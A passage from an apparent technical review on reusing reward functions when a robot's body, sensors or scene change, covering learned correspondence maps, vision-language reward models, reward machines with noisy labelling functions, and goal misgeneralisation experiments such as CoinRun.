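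| Fickinger and colleagues | Distances within one demonstration | A reward for imitating that demonstration |
| Chen and colleagues | Rewards in the new environment | A value function |

Both rewards in the table are for imitation, so, like a copied policy, they would still favour the old robot's path if a trapdoor opened on it. In the button test, the robot also received the task's true reward, so the extra reward did not have to represent the goal on its own.

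None of the five papers takes a reward function learned in the old description, converts it with a learned map and uses the result to train a new policy. Zhang and colleagues learned a map from new observations to old states, which is the direction this would need, but they used it to run old policies and to estimate a physical arm's position from video.

Converting a reward would probably be a harder test of the map, because training a new policy on the converted reward drives the robot towards any state where that reward is too high. The map is likely to be least accurate in states that were rare in its training data, and the new policy may visit many of them.

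Zhang and colleagues trained a map on correctly paired images and states, with and without the dynamics loss. Adding the loss slightly increased the map's error on randomly collected states but improved the transferred policy's performance. They explain that the policy reached states outside the training data, where a map trained only on the pairs was less reliable.

### Pairs chosen to correspond

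In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters chose environments they knew were similar. They made the three-legged cheetah by adding a leg to the two-legged one, and they made the second maze by reflecting the first. Both robots in the button test had to press the same button. A good map therefore existed, and the experiments tested whether the method could find it.

Kim and colleagues explain that no such map exists when a task needs joints that a human has and a robot lacks, because some of the human's states then have no meaningful counterparts among the robot's. Training would still return a map, since the networks always produce some output. An engineer might notice the problem from a high loss, but the mirror maze shows that even a loss of zero does not guarantee a correct map.

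The experimenters also knew the right answer, or could recognise it. They compared estimated positions with the simulator's records and learned maps with the true ones, and they watched whether the walker ran forwards. These checks are unavailable to an engineer who needs a map because nobody knows how the new description relates to the old one.

Chen and colleagues tested one pair of unrelated tasks, using the value function of a one-legged hopping robot to help an arm wipe a table. The hopping robot's value function did no harm, because the arm could learn from the table-wiping rewards instead. An agent that had only the hopping robot's reward would have had no other reward to learn from.

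## Robot and vision experiments: rewards computed in a shared representation

An engineer can encode the states of a new robot and an old one in a shared representation and compute the reward from that, instead of translating the new robot's states into the old one's. Gupta and colleagues did this, but they rewarded the new robot for following the old one's path. Later methods base the reward on progress towards a goal, so the new robot can take a different route. Most of them encode camera images, because a camera can film any two robots, whereas the robots' joint readings may have nothing in common.

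### Learning task progress from different bodies

In *XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) learn a reward from videos of different bodies doing the same task. The videos have no action records or labels showing which frames correspond.

An image encoder φ turns each frame into a code of 32 numbers. Its training method, temporal cycle-consistency, works as follows:

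1. Pick a random frame from one video, say frame 10.
2. Find the frame in a second video whose code is closest.
3. From there, find the closest frame in the first video.
4. Penalise the encoder by the squared difference in frame numbers. Returning to frame 10 costs nothing, while returning to frame 14 costs (14 − 10)² = 16.

Steps 2 and 3 actually use averages over all frames, with more weight on closer ones, so that the penalty changes smoothly during training. The encoder can keep the penalty low by giving similar codes to frames at the same stage of the task, even if one body works much faster than another.

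As with other forms of cycle-consistency, a low penalty does not guarantee the right pairing. If the codes for one body's video ran in reverse order, every cycle would still return to its starting frame. Sharing one encoder across bodies makes this unlikely, because the opening frames of their videos look alike.

The reward is the negative squared distance to a goal code g, which is the average code of the final frames of all the videos:

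r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is a constant that keeps the rewards in a convenient range.

The main test was a two-dimensional simulated world in which an agent pushes three blocks into a pink zone. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once, while the gripper often moves them one at a time and takes more than twice as long on average. For each body, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of the other three, froze it, and used the resulting reward to train a policy for the body it had not seen.

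The held-out bodies learned faster with this reward than with three other learned rewards, one of them based on Gupta and colleagues' method. They also learned at least as fast as they did with the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. The true reward stays at zero until a block arrives, whereas the learned one also rises as the blocks get closer.

Unlike most work on explicit maps, this experiment transferred a reward function to a new body and trained a new policy on it. However, only the body changed. The camera was still overhead and the pink zone was still at the top of the picture, so a reward for blocks in the pink zone and a reward for blocks at the top of the picture would both have worked.

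In a second test, which changed much more of the image, Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder only on real videos of people pushing an object, then used its reward to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that needed hand-labelled pairs of frames. The size of the advantage is uncertain because they took the earlier method's results from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

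### Comparing images with a sentence

XIRL needs videos of the task, but a vision-language model can compute a reward from a written description. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, has separate encoders for images and text, trained to give an image and its caption similar codes.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without further training. Their reward is the cosine similarity between the code t of a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the code v of the current camera image:

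R = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖).

This is 1 when the two codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish the two, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged success by watching the runs.

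They also changed how the simulator drew the humanoid while keeping its body and the sentence the same. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the original colours and 91% with more realistic ones. Moving the camera to a better position as well raised this to 100%. A simulated car learned to climb a hill only after they gave the scene realistic textures. They attribute this to CLIP's training data, which the realistic pictures resemble more closely. So a change in the picture can spoil the reward even when the robot's true state is the same.

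Model size also mattered. The humanoid learned to kneel every time with rewards from the largest public version of CLIP, but never with rewards from three smaller versions. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards in two visual settings.

### Reward models for many robots

By 2026, researchers were training vision-language models specifically to score robot videos. Most robot datasets contain few failures to train on, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create failures from successful videos, either by cutting the video short or by pairing it with an instruction that the robot did not carry out. Their model takes an instruction and a video and scores the video from 1 to 5.

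Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 runs by 14 types of robot. The larger of their two models had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. But its error reached 1.39 on one dataset from a two-armed robot, and GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across datasets. Each dataset has its own robots, scenes, cameras and tasks, so any of these could have caused the differences in error. They also kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, but did not do the same for the robots.

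The variety of failures in the training data mattered for the smaller model. Lee and colleagues trained one version without the created failures, so nearly all its examples of failure came from a single robot platform. Its error on that platform was about the same as the full version's (0.80 against 0.81), but its error over the whole benchmark was higher (1.45 against 0.85). Part of this gap may arise because they created many of the benchmark's failures in the same way as the training ones, although people checked the benchmark's labels.

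Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, test new robot bodies more directly. They trained their model on over a million videos of 21 types of robot, plus videos of people. It learned to estimate progress and to pick the better of two runs, which let it use failed runs that nobody had scored. They then filmed runs in new scenes at three institutions, using some robots that were not in the training data.

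The table shows how well two models ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and −1 means every pair is reversed. ReWiND is an older design with a much smaller network. Liang and colleagues trained it on the same videos.

| Test robot | In the training data? | Robometer | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, first site | Yes | 0.63 | −0.13 |
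| Franka, second site | Yes | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| Koch | No | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Trossen | No | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| SO-101 | No | 0.87 | −0.07 |

Robometer averaged 0.65 on familiar robots and 0.64 on new ones, so a new body by itself seems to have had little effect. But some test sets were small, with about 30 runs each for the Trossen and the SO-101. ReWiND's scores averaged close to zero. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to Robometer starting from a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text, but the difference in size may also have contributed.

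These rewards can train physical robots. In one task, Robometer's reward raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. In Lee and colleagues' own test, RoboReward raised the success rate for moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50% in a setting that was new to the model, while rewards from a human raised it to 75%.

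Later tests suggest that accuracy still depends on how familiar the data is. *D&A* (2026) uses a vision-language model with no reward training to describe the video and assess it in separate steps. On a new benchmark that none of the models had trained on, it scored 0.67, against 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. It also beat Robometer on RoboReward's benchmark and RoboReward on Robometer's.

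### Changed views and missing evidence

Filming the same run with two cameras isolates the effect of changing the description. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) found that switching cameras changed ReWiND's rewards by 18.5% and those of the paper's own method, DiTaR, by 3.2%. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted Robometer to a simulated task by giving it the camera's geometry as well as images. When the field of view changed, this reduced the error by about 21% compared with adapting the model on images alone.

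A camera can also miss the evidence altogether. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. None signalled when the view needed to judge the task was missing, so an agent training on such a reward would get no warning that the score had little to do with the task.

In the same tests, final scores ranked whole runs well enough to choose between them, but scores during a run tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. This weakens a common check on transfer, which is whether the reward rises during successful videos of a new robot. Robometer's rewards had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time in such videos, but a reward that only counted frames would have a correlation of 1.

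In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) filmed robots that made mistakes and then recovered or failed to. They changed the robot in one set of tests and the scene's lighting, clutter and appearance in another. Models that estimated forward progress well could still respond poorly when the robot undid its work, and such weaknesses persisted under both changes.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

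XIRL, CLIP and the robot reward models each apply one trained system to both the old and the new images. An engineer may instead have two encoders from separate training runs. Their codes for the same image usually differ, even if they contain the same information, because training can arrange that information in many ways.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) proposes representing each input as a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Both encoders process the same anchors or corresponding ones.

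Suppose the first encoder gives two anchors the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another input the code (0.6, 0.8). A second encoder rotates these codes by 90 degrees, and a third doubles their second coordinate.

| | First encoder | Rotated by 90° | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Anchor B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Input | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.6) |
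| Similarity to A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Similarity to B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The rotation changes every code but leaves both similarities the same, so a reward function or controller that uses the similarities works with either encoder. Mirroring and uniform rescaling also preserve the similarities, but stretching one direction or adding a constant to every code does not.

The method also requires both encoders' anchors to be listed in the same order. Listing the second encoder's anchors in the wrong order changes the input's similarities to 0.8 and 0.6, which describe a different input. Matching the anchors is therefore a form of labelling, like specifying that "state 3 is the left arm" in the symmetric maze. Using too few anchors can give different inputs the same similarities. With anchors at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the points (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) both have similarities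 of 0.6 and 0. Anchors also cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has lost.

### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

*R3L* (2024) applies relative representations to agents that drive a simulated racing car from images. It splits each agent's network into an encoder, which reads the image, and a controller, which chooses the action. The aim is to join, or "stitch", one agent's encoder to another agent's controller without further training. For example, the encoder from an agent trained on a green background might work with the controller from an agent that learned to drive slowly on another background.

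An encoder from one ordinary agent does not work with a controller from another, because agents' codes differ whenever their random seeds or training conditions differ. The anchors' codes also change while an encoder is learning, so the controller has to learn from a shifting code. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), R3L stabilizes the anchors' codes with a moving average. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, with R3L, controllers worked with encoders for other background colours with little or no loss of performance.

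*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) presents a later method that works with agents that have already finished ordinary training. It fits a transformation from one encoder's codes to another's, which allowed stitching even in a setting where the researchers could not get R3L to train.

These experiments transferred controllers, so they are only indirect evidence that a reward could transfer in the same way. A reward function that takes the similarities as input should work with a new encoder under the same conditions as a controller, but re-optimising a policy against that reward would be a harder test.

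### Familiar images or a simple transformation

Each stitched agent was a new combination, but its encoder had already trained on the background used in the test, and the anchors linked that encoder's codes to those of the other encoder. R3L's comparison agent, which had trained on several colours, failed on a colour it had not trained on. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward module gave meaningless rewards in a new scene it had not trained on, while a rule based on the simulator's physical state was unaffected.

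A shared encoder therefore needs training data that cover both domains, or at least resemble them. The resemblance can be loose. XIRL trained its encoder on human videos and not on the simulated arm, but both the videos and the simulation showed an object moving towards a goal. With separate encoders, the codes must differ only by a simple transformation, such as a rotation. This would often be true if capable models converge on similar representations, as some researchers argue.

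If the only sensors on Gupta and colleagues' tendon-driven arm measured tendon lengths and speeds, a reward computed from encoded images could not be applied directly. An image encoder cannot take these measurements as input, and an encoder trained on them may arrange its codes quite differently. The engineer could add a camera to give the reward the kind of input it already uses. Otherwise, the engineer would need tendon readings and images recorded at the same moments to learn how the two correspond.

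## Experiments with symbolic goals attached to new sensors

A goal such as "press the button" makes sense for a robot arm whether it has a camera or only tendon sensors. A designer can write such a goal in symbols and use a separate detector to determine from the robot's sensor readings which symbols are true. If the sensors change, the designer replaces the detector and keeps the goal.

### Reward machines

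The most studied format for such goals is the reward machine, which dates from 2018. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it over a set of symbols that stand for events the agent can detect, such as "at the coffee machine". In its simple form it has three parts:

1. a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and usually some final ones;
2. a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the symbols that are true now;
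3. a rule that gives the reward for each such step.

The machine states are separate from the environment's states and record progress through the task, so the reward can depend on the past. In the paper's running example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and taking it to the office, provided it never steps on a decoration. A reward based only on position can't express this task, because the reward for arriving at the office depends on whether the robot has coffee.

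*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short successful route on a 12 × 9 version of this grid. The machine starts in state u₀ ("no coffee yet"), and u₁ means "has coffee".

| Move | Cell | True symbols | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | 0 |
| Left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
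| Right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | office | finished | 1 |

The robot visits cell (4, 6) twice, in a different machine state each time. If it had gone straight down from the start, it would have reached the office while the machine was still in u₀, where "office" has no effect, and received no reward. The policy therefore takes both the cell and the machine state as input. The reward is Markov with respect to this pair, so standard learning algorithms apply.

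Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which Pnueli introduced in 1977, expresses goals as formulas. It adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes

(not decoration) until (coffee and ((not decoration) until office)).

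Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, use formulas of this shape and track them by progression, which rewrites the formula after each step to describe what remains to be done. When the robot reaches the coffee, the formula shrinks to "(not decoration) until office". It then becomes "true" if the robot reaches the office, or "false" if the robot steps on a decoration first. The successive formulas play the same role as reward machine states, and software can translate many such formulas into reward machines.

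### The labelling function

A labelling function connects both formats to the sensors. It takes the robot's observation, and in some versions its action too, and returns the set of symbols that are true. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) points out that a labelling function gives a meaning to every reward machine written in its symbols, so one function can serve many goals. Because neither format refers to cells or pixels, one goal can also be used with many sensors.

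On the coin grid, the goal would be a machine that outputs 1 when "at the coin" becomes true. With the original sensor, the labelling function checks whether the agent's column and row equal the coin's. With an overhead camera, the labelling function is an image classifier. The machine stays the same, although the robot may need a new policy. The goal machine also stays the same in a new world. If the coffee machine is in a different place in another building, only the labelling function has to account for that.

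A labelling function is a state abstraction because it merges all states in which the same symbols are true. This is safe only if the symbols determine the reward, which Parac and colleagues state as a requirement. If the only symbol is "coin", a sensor that better distinguishes gold from brass makes no difference to the reward. A designer who wants gold has to add a symbol and rewrite the reward machine, so the goal does not survive a change in the symbols it needs.

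### Small error rates over long episodes

Suppose a detector wrongly reports success on 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, it reports success at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), even if the robot never goes near the goal. A two-stage goal makes false successes less common. If the coffee and office detectors each have this error rate, a false "coffee" is followed by a false "office" in about 26% of episodes.

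A positive signal is even less reliable when the event it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues consider a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Because most cells have no coffee, false alarms are common relative to real detections, and a coffee signal is correct only 65% of the time. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the figure is 48%.

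Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured how label errors affect learning. Their agents moved around an 8 × 8 grid containing a triangle and a circle in each of three colours, and had to visit both red objects, then both blue, then both green. The experimenters flipped each true label with a fixed probability. One agent treated every label as correct. Another kept a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, and updated it using the detector's error rates and some facts about the world.

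| Chance of flipping each label | Episodes in which trusting labels gives a wrong machine state | Success when trusting labels | Success with a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

One of the facts is that every object has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the goal is to reach a red object, and the detector reports "red" but no shape. An agent that trusts labels concludes that it has finished. In the paper's worked example, the agent with a belief still puts the probability that it has not finished at 94%, because a false "red" is more likely than a missed shape. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the probability that it has finished rises to 84%.

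Errors have more chances to matter when a goal has more steps. Parac and colleagues tested agents that had to learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. In the coffee task, their method eventually matched a hand-written machine at all three noise levels. An older method that ignores noise did well with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones, and a recurrent network without a machine never solved the task consistently. When the goal was to visit a list of locations in order, performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

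In the list test, when the detector signaled a location, it was correct 80% of the time. Achieving this for a location that occupies one cell in 108 requires an accuracy of about 99.8% per step.

### Errors that repeat

The 63% figure assumes independent errors, but a real detector often makes the same mistake every time it sees the same thing. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) shows that treating repeated errors as independent can mislead an agent badly.

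In the Gold Mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it believes a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. After one dig, its belief that it has gold should be 0.3. If it treats a second dig in the same cell as new evidence, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after five digs it is 0.83. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so further digging there should leave the belief at 0.3. Agents that raised their belief with each dig learned to dig repeatedly in one spot. Agents that trusted the most likely label often dug at a pyrite cell rated 60% likely to be gold and went straight to the depot.

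Similar behaviour appeared in two tasks with image observations:

- In Traffic Light, an agent with a forward-facing camera had to collect a package without running a red light. Agents that trusted labels often reversed through the junction, where they could not see the light.
- In Kitchen, an agent had to make sure that three chores were done before leaving the house. Agents that treated each step as new evidence often stayed in the hall, while their belief that the kitchen was clean rose.

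Li and colleagues train a network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, so that it can learn which errors tend to occur together. Agents using this network did about as well as agents given the true labels in all four of the paper's tasks, including one where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress.

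However, this solution is less convenient in some ways than a separate labelling function. The network learns the states of one particular machine, so each new goal requires a new network, trained on histories labelled with the true machine states. The policies were also trained on true rewards, so the noisy labels affected the agents' beliefs about their progress but not their rewards. The experiments did not test what happens when the labels also produce the reward.

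That case is probably harder, because re-optimisation exploits errors in the reward. Parac and colleagues come closer to it in one test, where they computed rewards from the agent's belief and replaced the random noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Even agents with a correct, hand-written machine learned suboptimal policies.

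### Labels from a vision-language model

Until recently, an engineer had to program or train a labelling function for each new environment. A vision-language model can detect, for example, whether a drawer is open without being trained for the task. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was nearly as useful for tracking the Traffic Light machine as a detector trained on true labels.

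Parac and Ardon based their whole method on this idea, using Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, to label images. They tested it on the grid of coloured shapes, a simulated robot arm and a three-dimensional room seen from the agent's viewpoint. The table compares their method with two others that use the same model to evaluate the whole task, either by estimating progress or by judging success. The last column shows what the reward machine achieves with perfect labels.

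| Task | Model estimates progress | Model judges success | Model labels symbols | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 31% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: all six objects in colour order | 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Arm: open drawer and window | 63% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Arm: close and lock both | 10% | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Arm: put cube in drawer, open window | 2% | 0% | 73% | 72% |
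| Room: red, green, then blue box | 21% | 20% | 74% | 75% |

In most rows, labels from the model were as good as true ones. The exception is closing and locking the drawer and window, probably because the labels there were less accurate. On the grid, 99.6% of labels were right, but for "window fully open" only 59% were. Always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time, since the window was fully open in just 36% of the images. A different learning algorithm still succeeded 92% of the time with the same labels, so the reward learned from them was usable, and the 53% success rate reflects the algorithm as well as the detector.

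The arm could open the window reliably despite these poor labels, partly because the agent kept a belief and its machine included known facts, such as that a locked window cannot open. Agents that treated every label as correct succeeded in 59% of attempts to open both, compared with 98% for agents with a belief.

These results required more human input than simply asking the model a question. Experts wrote the symbols and machines used to train the policies, although in a separate test a language model produced an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The prompts described how to recognise each symbol (for example, an open window has its handle near the buttons). For the grid and the arm, each question came with one image where the symbol was true and one where it was false. Calculating the belief also requires the detector's error rates, which the experimenters estimated from labelled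 recordings. An engineer with a new camera would have to supply much of this again, but that is far less work than labelling a whole dataset.

The arm and room policies also learned entirely from recorded runs, so they could not explore and find images that fool the model. Agents explored while learning only on the grid, where the final detector was almost perfect.

### Learning the labels from reward

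If nobody can supply labels but the robot still receives rewards, it can work backwards from the rewards to the symbols. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, do this with an agent that knows the reward machine but not what any symbol looks like. The method alternates between two steps:

1. The agent acts. A neural network gives a probability for each symbol in each observation, and these probabilities pass through the machine to give a probability for each machine state. The policy uses these as input.
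2. The method compares the rewards that the machine predicts with those the agent received. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference, leaving the machine unchanged.

The tests used a small grid inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent observed either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. Its rewards came close to those of an agent with the true labelling function in both settings, and were closer with coordinates. A recurrent network that learned from rewards alone usually did much worse.

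Umili and colleagues gave higher rewards as the machine got closer to its final state, because a reward given only at the end would provide too little information about the symbols. For example, if the task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, failed episodes would provide no information about the symbols, and a success would show only that the last object was one of the three.

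Pannacci and colleagues avoid this by training on many tasks that share the same symbols. The agent receives only 1 for satisfying a formula, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise, but each formula constrains the symbols differently. On a Minecraft-like grid and in a continuous navigation environment, the agent performed nearly as well as an agent given the true labels, including on formulas it had not trained on. It also clearly outperformed a 2020 method by Kuo and colleagues, the only earlier method for handling many tasks with unknown symbols.

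Both methods need correct rewards in the new environment, so there must already be a way to detect there when the goal is satisfied. They would suit an engineer who can run the old sensor alongside the new camera for a while and use the old rewards to train the new labelling function. They don't help if the old sensor is gone.

### When several groundings fit

A grounding is an assignment of symbols to things in the observations. More than one grounding may fit the rewards, just as two maps fitted the symmetric T-shaped maze. In the task of visiting the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, swapping "pickaxe" and "lava" changes nothing, because the reward depends only on how many of the three the agent has visited. These three symbols can be permuted in 6 ways. Gems and empty cells play no part in the goal, so each can be labeled either "gem" or "empty cell", which gives 4 labelings for each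 permutation. Therefore 24 groundings predict every reward correctly, and only one of them is intended.

Umili and colleagues call unintended groundings that fit perfectly "reasoning shortcuts", and wrote an algorithm to count them. Five symbols have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible groundings. For tasks that combined unordered and ordered visits, an average of 27.3 groundings fit perfectly, including the intended one. When the tasks also included things to avoid, the average fell to 6. These counts assume that the agent has seen every possible sequence of events. With less data, more groundings would fit.

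An unintended grounding is harmless for the goal it was learned from, since all the rewards are still correct, but it causes harm when a later goal reuses the symbols. For example, a robot that has swapped "pickaxe" and "lava" will walk into the lava if its next goal is "reach the pickaxe and avoid lava".

Additional goals can rule out some groundings. Training on "always avoid lava" as well as the original task reduces the 24 groundings to 8, because it fixes which object is lava. Adding "pickaxe, then door" leaves 4, which differ only in how they label gems and empty cells. Order also helps in the coffee task, because a robot that swapped "coffee" and "office" would predict rewards for the wrong sequence. A few labelled observations would also identify the correct grounding, as they did for maps between robots.

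A neural reward machine treats "lava" as an arbitrary token, so renaming it would make no difference. A vision-language model selects a grounding differently, because it has learned from other data what people usually mean by the word. This removes the symmetry without any rewards, but the goal then depends on the model's interpretation of the word, which can be as unreliable as its labels for an open window.

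### Symbols built from skills

People or language models chose the symbols in all of these experiments, but an agent can also construct its own. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) builds on a 2014 result that an agent's skills determine which symbols it needs for planning. A skill is a longer action the agent has already learned, such as walking through a door. Each symbol stands for a set of situations that matter for combining skills, such as those in which a skill can start. "Door open" would be such a symbol, because the agent can walk through the door only when it is open.

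This grounds every symbol in the agent's own experience, but it makes the vocabulary less stable. According to Konidaris, adding new skills must produce a new representation. A goal written in the old symbols may then need translating, even if the sensors and the world are the same. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) takes the opposite approach and learns new skills from known symbols, which keeps the vocabulary fixed.

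There is less evidence on whether such symbols carry over to new tasks. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied a 2018 procedure by Konidaris and colleagues to skills that a robot had discovered for itself. It assessed the completeness and quality of the resulting symbols, but not whether they transferred. A robot with different sensors would have to relearn which readings allow each skill to start, and someone would still have to match its new symbols to the old ones.

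### What replacing the detector preserves

When an engineer attaches an existing reward machine to a new sensor, the order of the steps, the prohibitions and the size of each reward stay the same. No experiment is needed to confirm this, because the machine itself does not change. Most other methods for reusing a reward do not guarantee this, because a learned reward mixes the structure of the task with the way the sensors describe it.

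The labelling function now takes the place of the correspondence map. It has to recover only the few symbols in the goal, not the whole old state. In the coffee task, those symbols are coffee, the office and decorations, whatever body or camera the robot has. But the labelling function can fail in the same ways as the correspondence map, and the reward machine cannot detect the error. If a detector mistakes the tea machine for the coffee machine, the reward machine moves to u₁ as usual and gives a reward of 1 for delivering tea.

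A symbol may also have no counterpart in the new environment. In an office where someone brings coffee round on a trolley, "at the coffee machine" is never true, so a strict detector would leave the reward machine in u₀ forever. A looser detector could count the trolley, or a jar of instant coffee in a cupboard. Choosing a detector means deciding what the goal was for, which the reward machine doesn't specify.

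## Experiments where the features that marked the goal come apart

On the coin grid, "at the coin" and "in the bottom right corner" described the same cell until someone moved the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated features in this way to test agents trained to play video games. The agents kept the same screen and controls throughout, and their reward in training was always correct, but in the test they often followed the wrong feature.

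Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralisation can be more harmful, because a capable agent can reach bad states that an incapable one would not.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

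An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so they measured how often the agent would have run into an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

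Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for their agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

These agents have two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images, and its estimates were highest near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so even one agent may not have a single proxy goal.

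### Mazes, keys and monsters

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the goal's position during training helped less here than in CoinRun. Other agents trained with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

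A second maze separated colour from shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward did not specify which mattered. The brass token on the coin grid raised the same problem.

In Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

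The agent's own behaviour can also separate the features. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, while shields destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which shields are valuable because monsters are almost always around. In a 200-step test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the grid without monsters, and it switched to apples.

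Shah and colleagues' other main example was an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and scored far worse than it would have by acting randomly, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

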